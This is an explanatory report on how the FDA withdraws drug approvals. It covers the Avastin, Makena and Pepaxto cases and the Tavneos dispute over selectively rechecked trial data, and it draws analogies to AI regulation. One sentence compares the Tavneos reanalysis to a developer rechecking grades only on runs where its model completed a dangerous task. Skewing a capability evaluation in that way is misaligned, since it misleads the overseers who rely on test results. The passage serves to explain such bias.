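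A withdrawal can also turn out to be too broad. GSK withdrew the myeloma drug Blenrep soon after it failed a confirmatory trial in 2022, then brought it back in 2025 in combination with other drugs after new trials succeeded. Patients who might have benefited from that combination had to wait, but the FDA had much better evidence for approving it the second time.

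## How the FDA withdraws an approval the company wants to keep

Most sponsors give up an approval after a failed confirmatory trial, as Jazz did with Zepzelca and GSK did with Blenrep, so the FDA seldom has to overrule them. If a sponsor refuses, the agency can withdraw the approval anyway, but it must first give the sponsor a chance to argue its case. In an emergency, the government can suspend an approval immediately and hear the arguments afterwards.

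### Withdrawal by agreement

A sponsor may ask the FDA to end the approval of a drug it no longer sells, and it can apply again later. A separate provision of the federal rule, eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, lets the FDA tell a sponsor that a problem looks serious enough to take its drug off the market, and ask it to give up its right to a hearing. If the sponsor agrees, the FDA publishes a notice that briefly summarises both sides' reasons. The sponsor can therefore give up the approval without conceding that the drug is dangerous or ineffective.

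Most recent cases have ended by agreement under this provision. FDA's *Withdrawn CDER Product-Specific Guidances* (2026) has 16 entries for products on which the agency withdrew its advice to makers of generic copies, nearly always because the original approval had ended, so it covers only some withdrawals. Eleven of the 16 entries involve approvals that ended by agreement, including those for Ocaliva (for liver disease), Tazverik (for cancer) and Relyvrio (for the nerve disease ALS). Only two involve approvals that ended over the sponsor's objections.

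An approval can remain legally in force long after patients lose access to the drug. Amylyx announced in April 2024 that it was taking Relyvrio off the market because a larger trial had failed, but the notice withdrawing the approval did not appear until August 2025.

Gaffney (2024), in *Accelerated Removal*, listed 15 accelerated approvals withdrawn with the sponsor's consent between November 2011 and March 2024, and knew of only three withdrawals that sponsors had fought to the end. Some of the 15 may not have been fully voluntary. Karst (2011), in *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*, questioned whether a withdrawal is "truly voluntary when FDA requests it", since a sponsor that refuses can expect a public fight with the agency that regulates its other drugs.

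### The grounds for withdrawal

Section 505(e) of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) governs withdrawals of ordinary drug approvals. It requires the government to withdraw an approval, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, if it finds any of the following:

- Experience or tests show that the drug is unsafe under the conditions of use for which the FDA approved it.
- New evidence, taken together with the old, shows that the drug is "not shown to be safe" under those conditions.
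- New information, taken together with the old, leaves a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works as its label claims.
- The sponsor failed to file required patent information within 30 days of a written notice.
- The application contains an untrue statement of a material fact.

The government may also choose to withdraw an approval if the sponsor repeatedly fails to keep records or make reports, or does not correct poor manufacturing or a misleading label within a reasonable time.

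Only the first ground requires the FDA to prove that the drug is dangerous. Under the next two, the FDA can withdraw an approval that the evidence no longer supports. Suppose the FDA approved a drug because two trials of 200 patients found a benefit, and a trial of 3,000 patients then finds none. The agency can withdraw the approval without proving that the drug has no effect, because the three trials together do not amount to substantial evidence.

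The FDA needs new information to withdraw an approval. It cannot withdraw one just because it rereads the original application and decides that its reviewers were too lenient. This protects sponsors from changes of mind, but it also lets an approval based on weak evidence stay in place for years if nobody runs another study.

### From the notice to the courts

The FDA's drug centre, which reviews and approves most medicines, starts a contested withdrawal by publishing a notice with its reasons. Under the hearing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), the sponsor then has 30 days to request a hearing and 60 days to submit the studies it relies on. A sponsor that misses the 30-day deadline loses its right to a hearing. The notice also covers companies that sell identical or closely related drugs, so makers of generics have to respond as well.

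To get a hearing, the sponsor must point to specific facts that raise a "genuine and substantial issue". If the dispute is about whether the drug works, the sponsor may submit only adequate and well-controlled studies, so letters from satisfied doctors do not count. It must include all such studies it has, favourable or not, and explain point by point how each one meets the FDA's criteria. If no study qualifies, the FDA Commissioner can deny the hearing and withdraw the approval, which lawyers call summary judgment. The Supreme Court accepted this approach in 1973, when the FDA was removing from the market hundreds of older drugs that nobody had shown to work.

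If the drug centre recommends denying a hearing, its staff may not advise the Commissioner on that decision. An order denying a hearing must explain why each study the sponsor submitted falls short. The Commissioner can also rule for the sponsor and cancel the proposed withdrawal if the evidence is adequate.

If the Commissioner grants a hearing on a withdrawal, it need only begin "as soon as practicable". A hearing on the FDA's refusal to approve a new drug must normally begin within 90 days after the deadline for requesting it. A drug facing withdrawal normally stays on sale until the final order, so its sponsor has much less reason to complain about a slow hearing than a sponsor waiting for approval.

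A sponsor that loses can ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The court accepts the FDA's findings of fact if the record adequately supports them. The withdrawal takes effect during the review unless the court orders otherwise.

### Emergency suspension

The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend a drug's approval immediately after finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". The sponsor then gets an expedited hearing while the drug is off the market. The law forbids the Secretary to delegate this power, so FDA scientists who want a dangerous drug suspended immediately have to persuade a member of the cabinet.

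Phenformin is the standard example of a suspension for imminent hazard, and apparently the only one for a human drug. This diabetes pill could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. In July 1977, Secretary Joseph Califano declared phenformin an imminent hazard, but he gave doctors 90 days to move patients to other treatments, so sales did not stop at once. Doctors who wanted to keep using the drug asked a federal court to block the suspension, and the court refused.

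The FDA can, on its own, suspend the licence for a vaccine or other biologic if it has reasonable grounds to revoke the licence and believes there is a danger to health. It did this in August 2025 to Ixchiq, Valneva's vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne viral disease. Ixchiq contains a weakened live virus, and some recipients, many of them elderly, had fallen seriously ill with symptoms like those of the disease. In May, US health officials had recommended pausing its use in people aged 60 and over. The FDA lifted that recommendation in early August and changed the label, then suspended the licence on 22 August after reports of further cases.

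The Ixchiq suspension took effect immediately, while phenformin's took three months. This was partly because people with diabetes needed another treatment before they could safely stop taking phenformin, whereas a healthy traveller could go without the vaccine. An AI regulator with a similar power would have to ask whether a model's users could safely stop using it immediately, since a hospital that has built its records system on a model would need time to replace it.

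### The faster procedure for accelerated approvals

Accelerated approvals have their own withdrawal procedure, because sponsors accept them on condition that a later trial confirms the benefit. Until December 2022, a sponsor could insist on a public hearing with an advisory committee, even if a committee had already considered the same evidence. Congress then passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which replaced this hearing with a shorter set of steps.

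The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* gives four grounds for using the new procedure:

- The sponsor fails to carry out a required study with due diligence.
- The study fails to confirm the predicted benefit.
- Other evidence demonstrates that the drug is not shown to be safe or effective.
- The sponsor spreads false or misleading promotional material.

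The FDA must notify the sponsor and explain why it wants to withdraw the approval. The sponsor can then ask for a meeting with the Commissioner or a deputy chosen for the case, and can submit a written appeal. A deputy who decides the appeal must not have taken part in proposing the withdrawal or report to anyone, other than the Commissioner, who did. The FDA must also invite public comments and publish a response to them. The sponsor can demand that the FDA consult an advisory committee only if no committee has already advised on the matter.

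Congress set no deadlines for any of this. Gaffney argued that the law therefore gave the agency little power to move faster, despite the word "expedited". FDA draft guidance from December 2024 fills some of the gaps. The agency plans to consult an advisory committee before it proposes a withdrawal, which removes the sponsor's right to demand one later. It expects to give sponsors 30 days to appeal and the public 30 days to comment. A sponsor should normally rely on evidence the committee has already seen, so it cannot easily save a new analysis for the appeal.

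The draft also leaves a sponsor with fewer useful arguments. The official deciding the appeal will generally withdraw the approval "in the absence of unusual circumstances" if the trial did not confirm the benefit or the evidence does not show that the drug is safe and effective. A sponsor can still ask for leniency, but the official does not have to answer that request in detail.

Three sponsors have contested the withdrawal of an accelerated approval through to a final decision, and all three lost. Two of the cases began before FDORA and one after it.

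### Avastin

In February 2008, the FDA approved Avastin (bevacizumab) for metastatic breast cancer (cancer that has spread) in patients whose tumours lacked high levels of the protein HER2. The agency's advisers had voted 5 to 4 against approval. Avastin was already on sale for other cancers, and its sponsor, Genentech, had tested it in breast cancer in a trial called E2100, which compared the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel alone with paclitaxel plus Avastin. Adding Avastin delayed the growth of the cancer, but patients did not live significantly longer.

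Genentech proposed using two trials already running, AVADO and RIBBON1, to confirm Avastin's benefit. Both randomly assigned patients to chemotherapy with or without Avastin. *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010) compared the results for progression-free survival.

| Trial | Chemotherapy | Gain in median progression-free survival | Reduction in the rate of growth or death |
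|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 5.5 months | 52% |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 0.9 months | 38% |
| RIBBON1 | A taxane or an anthracycline | 1.2 months | 36% |
| RIBBON1 | Capecitabine | 2.9 months | 31% |

These gains were all statistically significant, so in a narrow sense the confirmatory trials succeeded. But the FDA had told Genentech that the trials would have to show either a gain about as large as the one in E2100 or longer survival, and they showed neither. Avastin also caused bleeding, strokes, heart attacks and holes in the bowel. Between 0.8% and 1.2% of patients in the breast cancer trials died from causes attributed to the drug. Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer drug office, concluded that a short delay in tumour growth was not worth these risks.

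E2100 may have overestimated the benefit because it stopped early, after 357 patients had died or seen their cancer grow, instead of the planned 546. Random variation makes a trial's running result drift up and down, and researchers are more likely to stop for success when it has drifted up. Pazdur suggested that the 5.5-month figure was such a "random high".

Another explanation from Genentech's supporters was that Avastin works especially well with paclitaxel. Neither confirmatory trial had repeated the exact combination in E2100, so the results did not rule this out. But Pazdur found no clinical or laboratory evidence for it. Genentech had also proposed AVADO and RIBBON1 expecting Avastin's effect to be similar with any of these chemotherapy drugs, which made it hard for the company to argue afterwards that they were the wrong trials.

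Many patients wrote to the FDA that Avastin had helped them. Pazdur accepted that some might have benefited, but they had all taken it with chemotherapy, so nobody could tell from a single patient which drug had worked. Researchers also hadn't found a way to predict which patients Avastin would help.

The FDA proposed withdrawing Avastin's breast cancer approval in December 2010, after its advisory committee voted 12 to 1 in favor. Genentech requested a hearing, which was held in June 2011. According to Karst, the committee voted unanimously against the company on every question, including whether to keep the approval while Genentech ran another trial. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg then ruled against the company in a 69-page decision. Pink Sheet's *Avastin Loses Its Breast Cancer Claim* reported that she chose withdrawal over a narrower indication because Genentech had not identified a group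 of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. Genentech did not appeal.

The withdrawal of Avastin's breast cancer approval took effect on 18 November 2011 (FDA, 2012). The drug stayed on the market for its other uses, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer.

### Makena

Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate) is a weekly injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who have already had one. The FDA approved it in February 2011 because fewer women gave birth before 37 weeks on Makena than on placebo in Trial 002. That trial had not shown that the babies were healthier, so the sponsor had to run a larger trial, Trial 003, to find out.

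Trial 003 randomly assigned 1,708 women to Makena or placebo, nearly four times as many as Trial 002. Births before 35 weeks occurred in 11.0% of the Makena group and 11.5% of the placebo group, and babies in the Makena group were no less likely to die or have serious complications. The FDA had approved Makena because of an effect on early births, which Trial 003 did not repeat.

The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena's approval in October 2020. The sponsor, which the drug company Covis soon acquired, requested a hearing. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) sets out both sides' arguments. Covis conceded that Trial 003 had not confirmed a benefit to babies, but argued that the trial had tested Makena in the wrong women, because most lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of early birth than the women in Trial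 002. With fewer early births to prevent, the trial might have been too small to detect an effect.

The theory that Makena helped only high-risk women was reasonable, and the FDA tested it. If it were true, the drug should have worked better in the high-risk women within each trial. The drug centre found no such pattern in the risk factors it examined, including race, and no effect in any subgroup that researchers had specified before Trial 003 began. Covis presented a new analysis in which women whose previous baby had come especially early seemed to benefit more, but the same analysis of Trial 002 did not show this. One of Covis's new measures also treated a miscarriage or stillbirth the same as a live birth.

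When the hearing finally took place in October 2022, the advisers voted 15 to 0 that Trial 003 had not confirmed the benefit, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that Makena worked. They supported withdrawal by 14 to 1, whereas an earlier committee had recommended it by only 9 to 7 in 2019.

Covis then asked for time to let patients finish treatment and to use up its stock. The FDA refused, according to RAPS's *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*. In April 2023, the FDA announced that Makena and its generic versions had lost their approval that day. Makena had been the only approved treatment for preventing early labour, as BioPharma Dive noted, which helps to explain why some doctors and patients fought to keep it.

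Makena stayed on sale throughout the 30 months between the proposal and the final order. Most of that time was spent on waiting and preparation. The FDA took ten months to grant the hearing and another 14 to hold it. The acting Commissioner had to step aside because of her earlier work on the case, the two sides argued over documents, and the officer who presided over the hearing also had duties related to Covid-19.

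### Pepaxto

Pepaxto (melphalan flufenamide) received accelerated approval in February 2021 for patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, who had already had at least four treatments. The FDA relied on response rates in a trial with no comparison group. The confirmatory trial, OCEAN, randomly assigned patients to Pepaxto or an established drug, pomalidomide, each combined with a steroid.

The FDA received OCEAN's results about ten weeks after the approval. Pepaxto did not significantly delay the cancer's growth in the analysis planned in advance, and patients taking it appeared to die sooner. The Hospitalist reports that 47.6% of patients on Pepaxto had died, compared with 43.4% on pomalidomide, and that median survival was 5.3 months shorter on Pepaxto.

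Pepaxto's sponsor, Oncopeptides, took the drug off the US market in October 2021. Citeline's *239 Days* said no drug had ever been removed sooner after an accelerated approval. Oncopeptides also asked the FDA to withdraw the approval but retracted the request three months later. Sales never resumed. In September 2022, the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 2 that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks, and in July 2023 the agency used FDORA's procedure for the first time.

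According to the law firm Troutman (2024), Oncopeptides appealed, arguing that OCEAN had met its main goal and that the effect on survival differed greatly with age. The company proposed keeping Pepaxto on the market, perhaps for a narrower group of patients, while it ran more studies. Differences between age groups can be real, but a sponsor that looks through enough subgroups of a failed trial will usually find one that did well by chance. The FDA had already told Oncopeptides in 2021 that it would need another trial to test whether the age difference was real.

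Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for biologics and had no part in proposing the withdrawal, decided the appeal. According to Tobolowsky and Butler (2024) in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, Marks considered only whether Pepaxto should keep its existing approval. The withdrawal procedure did not cover whether the drug might work in a narrower group. The FDA (2024) announced the withdrawal on two grounds, either of which would have been enough: the trial had not confirmed the benefit, and the evidence did not show that the drug was safe or effective.

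### How much time the new procedure saved

The FDA withdrew Pepaxto seven and a half months after proposing to do so, compared with 11 months for Avastin and 30 for Makena. The comparison changes if the time is counted from the confirmatory trial results.

| | Avastin for breast cancer | Makena | Pepaxto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | February 2008 | February 2011 | February 2021 |
| Confirmatory trial | AVADO and RIBBON1: smaller gain than before | Trial 003: no effect | OCEAN: no confirmed benefit, shorter survival |
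| Results available | November 2009 | March 2019 | May 2021 |
| FDA proposes withdrawal | December 2010 | October 2020 | July 2023 |
| Final order | November 2011 | April 2023 | February 2024 |
| Months from results to proposal | 13 | 19 | 26 |
| Months from proposal to order | 11 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Months from results to order | 24 | 49 | 33.5 |

Pepaxto's withdrawal took longer, from trial results to final order, than Avastin's had under the old rules. FDORA shortened only the last stage, which the FDA took more than two years to reach. Oncopeptides caused some of that delay by asking for withdrawal and then changing its mind. But another nine months passed between the advisers' vote and the FDA's proposal to withdraw approval, and FDORA was already in force for six of them.

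Even in the last stage, only the wait for a hearing or meeting got shorter. Oncopeptides had its meeting within three months of the proposal, while Genentech waited six months for a hearing and Covis two years. The wait was shorter partly because FDORA meant the FDA didn't need a second advisory committee. In all three cases, the final decision came about five months after the hearing or meeting.

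Avastin is the better baseline for judging the reform, because the pandemic and a long public campaign also slowed the Makena case. Compared with Avastin, the new procedure saved three or four months. Even that may overstate the improvement, because Pepaxto was an easy case. The drug was already off the US market, patients had died sooner on it, and Gaffney notes that the FDA received only four public comments. The process still took considerable work. In Pink Sheet's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined Marks Says*, Marks said that "over 60 different meetings about a single drug is a lot". Nobody yet knows how the procedure would work against a sponsor with a profitable drug and vocal patients.

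FDORA may also save time by making sponsors less likely to fight, since refusing now keeps a drug on the market for less time than it used to. Ocaliva may be an example. Pink Sheet reported that FDA advisers voted overwhelmingly against the drug in September 2024. Its approval ended by agreement 14 months later. That was only three months less than the FDA took to withdraw Pepaxto after its advisers voted, so withdrawal by agreement can also be slow.

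The three cases differed most in how long the trial results took to arrive, before any legal dispute began. Avastin's results arrived 21 months after approval and Pepaxto's after ten weeks, because their trials were well advanced when the FDA approved the drugs. Makena's took more than eight years, over three times as long as the contested withdrawal that followed. Gaffney expects FDORA's rules on starting confirmatory trials early to speed up withdrawals more than its new procedure will, and these dates support his view.

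## Tavneos and approvals based on undisclosed results

Avastin, Makena and Pepaxto lost their approvals after new trials gave disappointing results. In April 2026, the FDA proposed to withdraw approval of Tavneos (avacopan) because of an old result that the sponsor had never shown the agency. Tavneos is a capsule for a rare disease in which the immune system attacks small blood vessels. ChemoCentryx developed the drug and won ordinary approval for it in October 2021, and Amgen bought the company a year later.

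In the Federal Register (2026), the FDA's drug centre argues that approval of Tavneos should be withdrawn because there is no longer substantial evidence that the drug works and because the application contained untrue statements of material fact. The second ground could end the approval even if Tavneos works.

Amgen accepts most of the dates and figures, many of which the FDA took from Amgen's own answers to its questions, but disputes the FDA's interpretation of them. The FDA alleges that ChemoCentryx staff manipulated the trial, while Amgen describes the same steps as quality control. The FDA's account remains an allegation unless the Commissioner upholds it.

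### The result ChemoCentryx needed

The disease, ANCA-associated vasculitis, can destroy the kidneys and lungs. Doctors usually treat it with rituximab or cyclophosphamide, which suppress the immune system, and with high doses of steroids such as prednisone. Long steroid treatment can cause diabetes, fractures and serious infections, so ChemoCentryx hoped that avacopan could replace much of it.

The company's main trial, ADVOCATE, randomly assigned 331 patients to avacopan or a tapering course of prednisone. Everyone also took rituximab or cyclophosphamide. The trial measured remission at week 26 and sustained remission at week 52. Patients counted as in remission if they scored zero on a standard scale of disease activity and had not taken steroids for vasculitis in the previous four weeks. Steroids for other reasons, such as an allergic reaction, were allowed. Patients who missed an assessment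 counted as failures unless they had seen a trial doctor at another visit within a set period. A committee that did not know which drug each patient had taken applied these rules.

ChemoCentryx first planned to show only that avacopan was not much worse than prednisone, which statisticians call non-inferiority. In 2016, the FDA told the company that it would not consider approval unless avacopan did better than prednisone on sustained remission at week 52. That test is harder to pass but more informative, because similar results could mean either that both drugs work or that the rituximab and cyclophosphamide produced most of the benefit in both groups.

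### Two database locks in fifteen days

In a blinded trial, staff check the data and lock the database against changes before anyone who will analyse the results learns which patients took which drug. Medpace, the contractor that managed ADVOCATE's data, locked the database on 5 November 2019. Three days later, ChemoCentryx's chief medical officer received the results. Sustained remission was more common on avacopan (62.7%) than on prednisone (54.9%), but the p-value was 0.1025. If the two drugs were equally good, a difference at least that large would appear in about one trial in ten. The trial's limit was one in twenty, so avacopan failed the test the FDA had set.

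According to the FDA, the next day the chief medical officer asked the company's director of biostatistics to verify the result and wrote, "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here." Medpace then compared the committee's paper forms with the database and reported "no findings". On 12 November, an outside statistician confirmed that the analysis was correct.

On the same day, the director of biostatistics searched the unblinded data for patients with a disease score of zero whom the committee had marked as not in remission after they took steroids. He and the chief medical officer also checked how the committee had handled missed visits. They chose nine patients for a new decision, six from the avacopan group and three from the prednisone group.

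Before sending out the nine cases, the company checked whether changing their classifications could make the difference between the groups statistically significant. On 13 November, the outside statistician calculated the result assuming that five of the six avacopan patients would move to sustained remission and none of the prednisone patients would. Under that assumption, the difference was significant.

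The committee's chairman received the nine cases on 14 November. He did not know which drug each patient had taken, but a table sent with the files pointed him to the relevant facts, such as steroid use or an unscheduled visit. He reclassified five of the six avacopan patients as being in sustained remission, as the calculation had assumed. Medpace changed the database and locked it again on 20 November. The rate of sustained remission on avacopan was now 65.7%, and the p-value was 0.0132. ChemoCentryx gave the FDA only this second result.

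### Why blind judgments did not remove the bias

Suppose a trial of a useless drug has 100 patients in each group, and 50 in each group go into remission. In each group, the committee records five remissions as failures and five failures as remissions, so the total stays at 50. The sponsor then looks for treated patients wrongly recorded as failures, finds all five and sends their cases to a blinded expert, who corrects them. The treated group now has 55 recorded remissions and the other group has 50. Each correction is accurate, but the drug looks effective because nobody corrected the other 15 mistakes.

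The FDA argues that the ADVOCATE search was one-sided in the same way. The committee had marked all nine patients as failures at week 26, week 52 or both, and the search would not have found patients whom the committee had wrongly marked as in remission. The three prednisone patients could not have changed the result at week 52, because two had left the trial too early and the third had used steroids in a way that ruled out sustained remission. ChemoCentryx did not ask the chairman to reconsider their status at week 52.

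The FDA believes that the two executives would probably not have looked for mistakes if avacopan had succeeded the first time. A sponsor that rechecks its data only after a failure gives a useless drug a second chance to pass, so the risk of a false success is higher than the limit set for the trial. Robert Gibbons, a biostatistician who supports Amgen's case, replies that the company only applied the planned test to corrected data, without trying a new outcome or statistical method. That is true, but the choice of which data to correct still came after the result.

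An AI developer would bias a capability test in the same way if it rechecked grades only for runs in which its model had completed a dangerous task.

### What ChemoCentryx told the FDA

Approving Tavneos was a close decision even though the FDA didn't know about the first result. The FDA's main review team recommended against approval, and outside advisers voted 10 to 8 that its balance of benefit and risk was good enough. The director of the responsible division recommended approval anyway. He noted that the disease was rare and patients had few options, and he relied heavily on avacopan's apparent superiority at week 52. The FDA now says he would not have recommended approval if he had known about the first analysis.

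In December 2020, the reviewers asked ChemoCentryx when it had finalised its documents and unblinded the data, because they worried that it might have chosen its statistical methods after seeing the results. ChemoCentryx replied that it had finished its analysis plan before "the freeze of the study database, which occurred on 20 November 2019". It did not mention the lock on 5 November or the analysis that followed. In its report on the trial, the company also gave 20 November as the date of the lock, and said that the study team did not know who had taken which drug until after the lock. The FDA calls this untrue, because company staff had seen unblinded results by 8 November.

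Amgen (2026) denies that any of these statements was false. It argues that Medpace did lock the database on 20 November and that ChemoCentryx never wrote that this was the only lock. It says ChemoCentryx answered the question about its analysis plan correctly, because the company had approved the plan in October, before either date. Amgen also argues that the study team stayed blinded, since only a few authorised people saw the results. It holds that the law covers false statements but not omissions, and that no regulation required ChemoCentryx to describe the nine cases.

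Amgen's argument about the literal wording is reasonable, but the answer was misleading. The reviewers wanted to know whether anyone had seen the data too early, and "the freeze" implied that the data had been frozen only once. FDA rules also require an application to include the results of a trial's statistical analyses. ChemoCentryx knew how to report a late correction, because the same trial report disclosed minor errors in another measure and gave both the original and revised figures. Amgen itself calls it "unfortunate" that the application did not mention the nine cases, and says it would have handled them differently.

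### How the first result came out

Shareholders sued ChemoCentryx for securities fraud on 5 May 2021, one day after the FDA published its briefing for the advisers and before Tavneos was on sale. The lawsuit let the shareholders' lawyers obtain internal documents and question company staff under oath, which they did in 2024. Their paid expert, Marc Walton, described the first analysis and the nine cases in a report that the lawyers filed in court on 29 May 2025.

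The FDA asked Amgen for a full account on 23 July 2025. According to the Federal Register notice, Amgen's reply a month later confirmed the main facts in Walton's report. By then, more than five and a half years had passed since the first lock, and Tavneos had been on the market for nearly four years. Amgen says it also learned of the nine cases through the lawsuit, years after they happened.

The court ruled for ChemoCentryx in August 2025. The FDA points out that the judge's opinion did not address the alleged manipulation. Amgen stresses that the shareholders failed to prove any of the challenged statements false. It also complains that Walton saw just part of the record, including only one of the two days of the chief medical officer's testimony.

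During its review, the FDA had asked ChemoCentryx several times how the committee decided on remission, and it had reproduced the company's main result from the submitted data. But those data already contained the five changes, so repeating the analysis could not reveal them. Amgen says records of the changes were in the trial's master file, which regulators could inspect. To find them, an inspector would have needed a reason to look or a routine practice of comparing every locked version of a database.

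ADVOCATE was also the only trial meant to prove that Tavneos works. A second trial might have contradicted its result even if no one had discovered the first analysis. The FDA now normally accepts one main trial plus confirmatory evidence, so it depends more on each sponsor to report that trial completely.

In January 2026, the FDA asked Amgen to give up the approval within seven business days, and Amgen refused. Amgen says the agency cited only the lack of evidence then and added the charge of untrue statements later, although it already had the same facts. The FDA argues in the notice that withdrawal is necessary to discourage deception, because otherwise a company caught after approval could keep selling its drug while it reanalysed the data in search of a better result.

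### Liver injuries and an unfinished study

The FDA knew before approval that Tavneos could harm the liver. By October 2024, it had identified 76 cases of liver injury that the drug had possibly or probably caused. Of these patients, 54 went to hospital and eight died. Seven had vanishing bile duct syndrome, confirmed by biopsy. In this condition, which nobody had expected Tavneos to cause, the small bile ducts inside the liver disappear.

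By January 2026, Amgen knew of 31 cases of the syndrome, 27 of them from Japan and none from the United States or the European Union. Nine of the 15 patients with a confirmed diagnosis had died. Amgen suggests that genetic differences may explain why most cases were Japanese, or that Japanese doctors found liver damage later because the Japanese label did not specify how often to test for it. The US label has specified tests every four weeks for the first six months. More than 8,000 Americans have taken Tavneos, so if none has developed the syndrome, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 2,700 on the US risk. However, doctors do not report every case, so there may be US cases that Amgen does not know about.

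The FDA has proposed to withdraw Tavneos because, it argues, the drug has no proven benefit to outweigh the risk to the liver. Amgen replies that doctors can manage the risk with regular blood tests, and that the FDA was slow to warn them. In April 2024, the company asked to add the syndrome to the label. By its account, the FDA requested more information that October and took no further action until it issued a public warning in March 2026.

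When the FDA approved Tavneos, it ordered a safety study, which has enrolled only 21 of its planned 300 patients. The study is a randomised trial, planned to last at least five years, that measures both liver safety and whether the drug works. If it had recruited on time, the FDA and Amgen would have new evidence to discuss instead of arguing over patients treated before 2020, and that evidence might have settled much of their dispute.

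### Amgen's case for keeping the drug

Amgen's best evidence is a new review of ADVOCATE by the Duke Clinical Research Institute. The FDA turned down Amgen's offer of such a review in January 2026, but the company went ahead. Duke's experts judged the patients again without knowing their treatment or the earlier decisions. While they were working, the FDA published the treatment groups of the nine disputed patients, so Duke had its experts confirm they had not seen this information.

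The table compares the three sets of decisions on sustained remission at week 52. The differences are adjusted for patients' disease type and other treatment, so they do not exactly match the gaps between the percentages.

| | Avacopan | Prednisone | Estimated difference (95% confidence interval) | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lock, 5 November 2019 | 104 of 166 (62.7%) | 90 of 164 (54.9%) | 8.4 points (−1.7 to 18.5) | 0.1025 |
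| Second lock, 20 November 2019 | 109 of 166 (65.7%) | 90 of 164 (54.9%) | 12.5 points (2.6 to 22.3) | 0.0132 |
| Duke review, 2026 | 102 of 166 (61.4%) | 86 of 164 (52.4%) | 9.8 points (−0.3 to 19.9) | 0.056 |

Duke's result narrowly missed the standard for superiority but met the standard for non-inferiority, which allowed avacopan to be up to 20 points worse than prednisone. Amgen argues that non-inferiority is valuable in itself, because the typical patient on avacopan took over 80% less steroid. Doctors might well prefer a drug that controls the disease equally well with fewer steroids. But in 2016, before the trial began, the FDA had rejected non-inferiority as a basis for approval.

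In April, before Duke finished, the FDA had argued that no further review could rescue ADVOCATE, because each new analysis adds another opportunity for a chance finding and different experts can reach different decisions on the same records. This objection seems too strong for a single, complete and blinded review, which avoids the selective search of 2019. The FDA itself relied on a Duke review when it lifted the restrictions on rosiglitazone. Amgen also cites the heart drug Entresto, for which the FDA asked a new committee to reconsider all 566 suspected heart failure hospitalizations that the first committee had rejected. That review added about 104 events to the Entresto group and 124 to the comparison group. This example supports Duke's approach much better than it supports the choice of nine patients in 2019.

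Even so, avacopan failed to show superiority in both complete sets of blinded decisions. It succeeded only after ChemoCentryx picked cases for a second look. Amgen also offers an analysis that excludes the five patients whose classifications changed, in which avacopan still shows superiority. But the committee had originally counted all five as failures on avacopan, and the analysis excludes nobody from the prednisone group, so it keeps much of the same bias. The results at the first lock and in Duke's review are similar enough to suggest that avacopan may have a modest benefit, but they do not prove it by the FDA's standard.

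Amgen also defends the 2019 decisions. The trial's plans allowed named staff to check unblinded results for "completeness and internal consistency", and the committee's charter let the sponsor raise questions about cases. Medpace had also queried four of the nine patients in October 2019, before the first lock, and the chief medical officer had agreed that they could count as in remission. This is good evidence that some of the mistakes were real. However, only two of those four were among the five patients whose reclassification changed the result. At a meeting before the data were unblinded, the chief medical officer had listed another of the five as a failure, though Duke later judged that this patient was in sustained remission.

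The charter, which barred changes to the electronic database after the lock, is harder for Amgen to explain. The FDA's *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026) also quotes a passage in the trial protocol that places the committee's review of disease scores "before data finalization and unblinding". Amgen argues that the charter did not forbid every later review. Its stronger objection is that the FDA cites guidance on reporting late data changes that the agency did not finalise until 2025.

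Amgen's evidence from ordinary medical practice includes seven studies comparing patients on avacopan with patients on other treatments. In the largest, which used US insurance claims, 24.3% of 183 avacopan patients relapsed within a year, compared with 28.1% of 4,096 others. After adjustment, the relapse rate was 19% lower on avacopan, but the confidence interval ran from 41% lower to 13% higher. The other six compared avacopan patients with historical groups, so changes in medical care over time could explain some of the differences. These studies offer some support for the drug, but they cannot replace a randomised trial.

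About 3,500 Americans were taking Tavneos in February 2026. Many patients told the FDA that it had saved their lives or spared them the effects of prednisone. As with Avastin, such accounts cannot prove that the drug works, but they show what patients could lose if it were withdrawn suddenly. Patients who are stable on Tavneos would need time to change treatment safely, and some would have to take more steroids.

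### Decisions in Europe, Canada and the United States

The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the ADVOCATE paper on 29 June 2026 because of concerns about its data. The European Union revoked Tavneos's authorisation in early August. European regulators had found "serious breaches" of the trial's protocol (Kansteiner, 2026, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol as EU regulators dissect*).

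Canada's regulator, Health Canada, also decided that the evidence no longer supported the drug, but chose to phase it out. In *TAVNEOS (avacopan)*, it tells doctors not to start new patients on the drug and lets existing patients continue until 22 May 2027. This gives existing patients six months to change treatment without exposing more people to a drug with an unproven benefit.

Amgen has asked the FDA to drop its proposal or, failing that, to hold a hearing before an advisory committee. Wexler's *UK advocates prepare for potential withdrawal of AAV therapy* says US regulators were still weighing withdrawal on 31 August 2026. Because Tavneos has an ordinary approval, the FDA cannot use the faster procedure it used for Pepaxto. A final order by early December 2026 would have come faster than in any of the three contested withdrawals of accelerated approvals. If the case takes as long after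 the proposal as Avastin's did, the order will come around March 2027, and if it takes as long as Makena's, around October 2028.

Tavneos stays on sale in the meantime, and FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS* (2026) advises doctors to discuss the alternatives with their patients.

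## How AI capability findings are overturned and who can change a model's legal status

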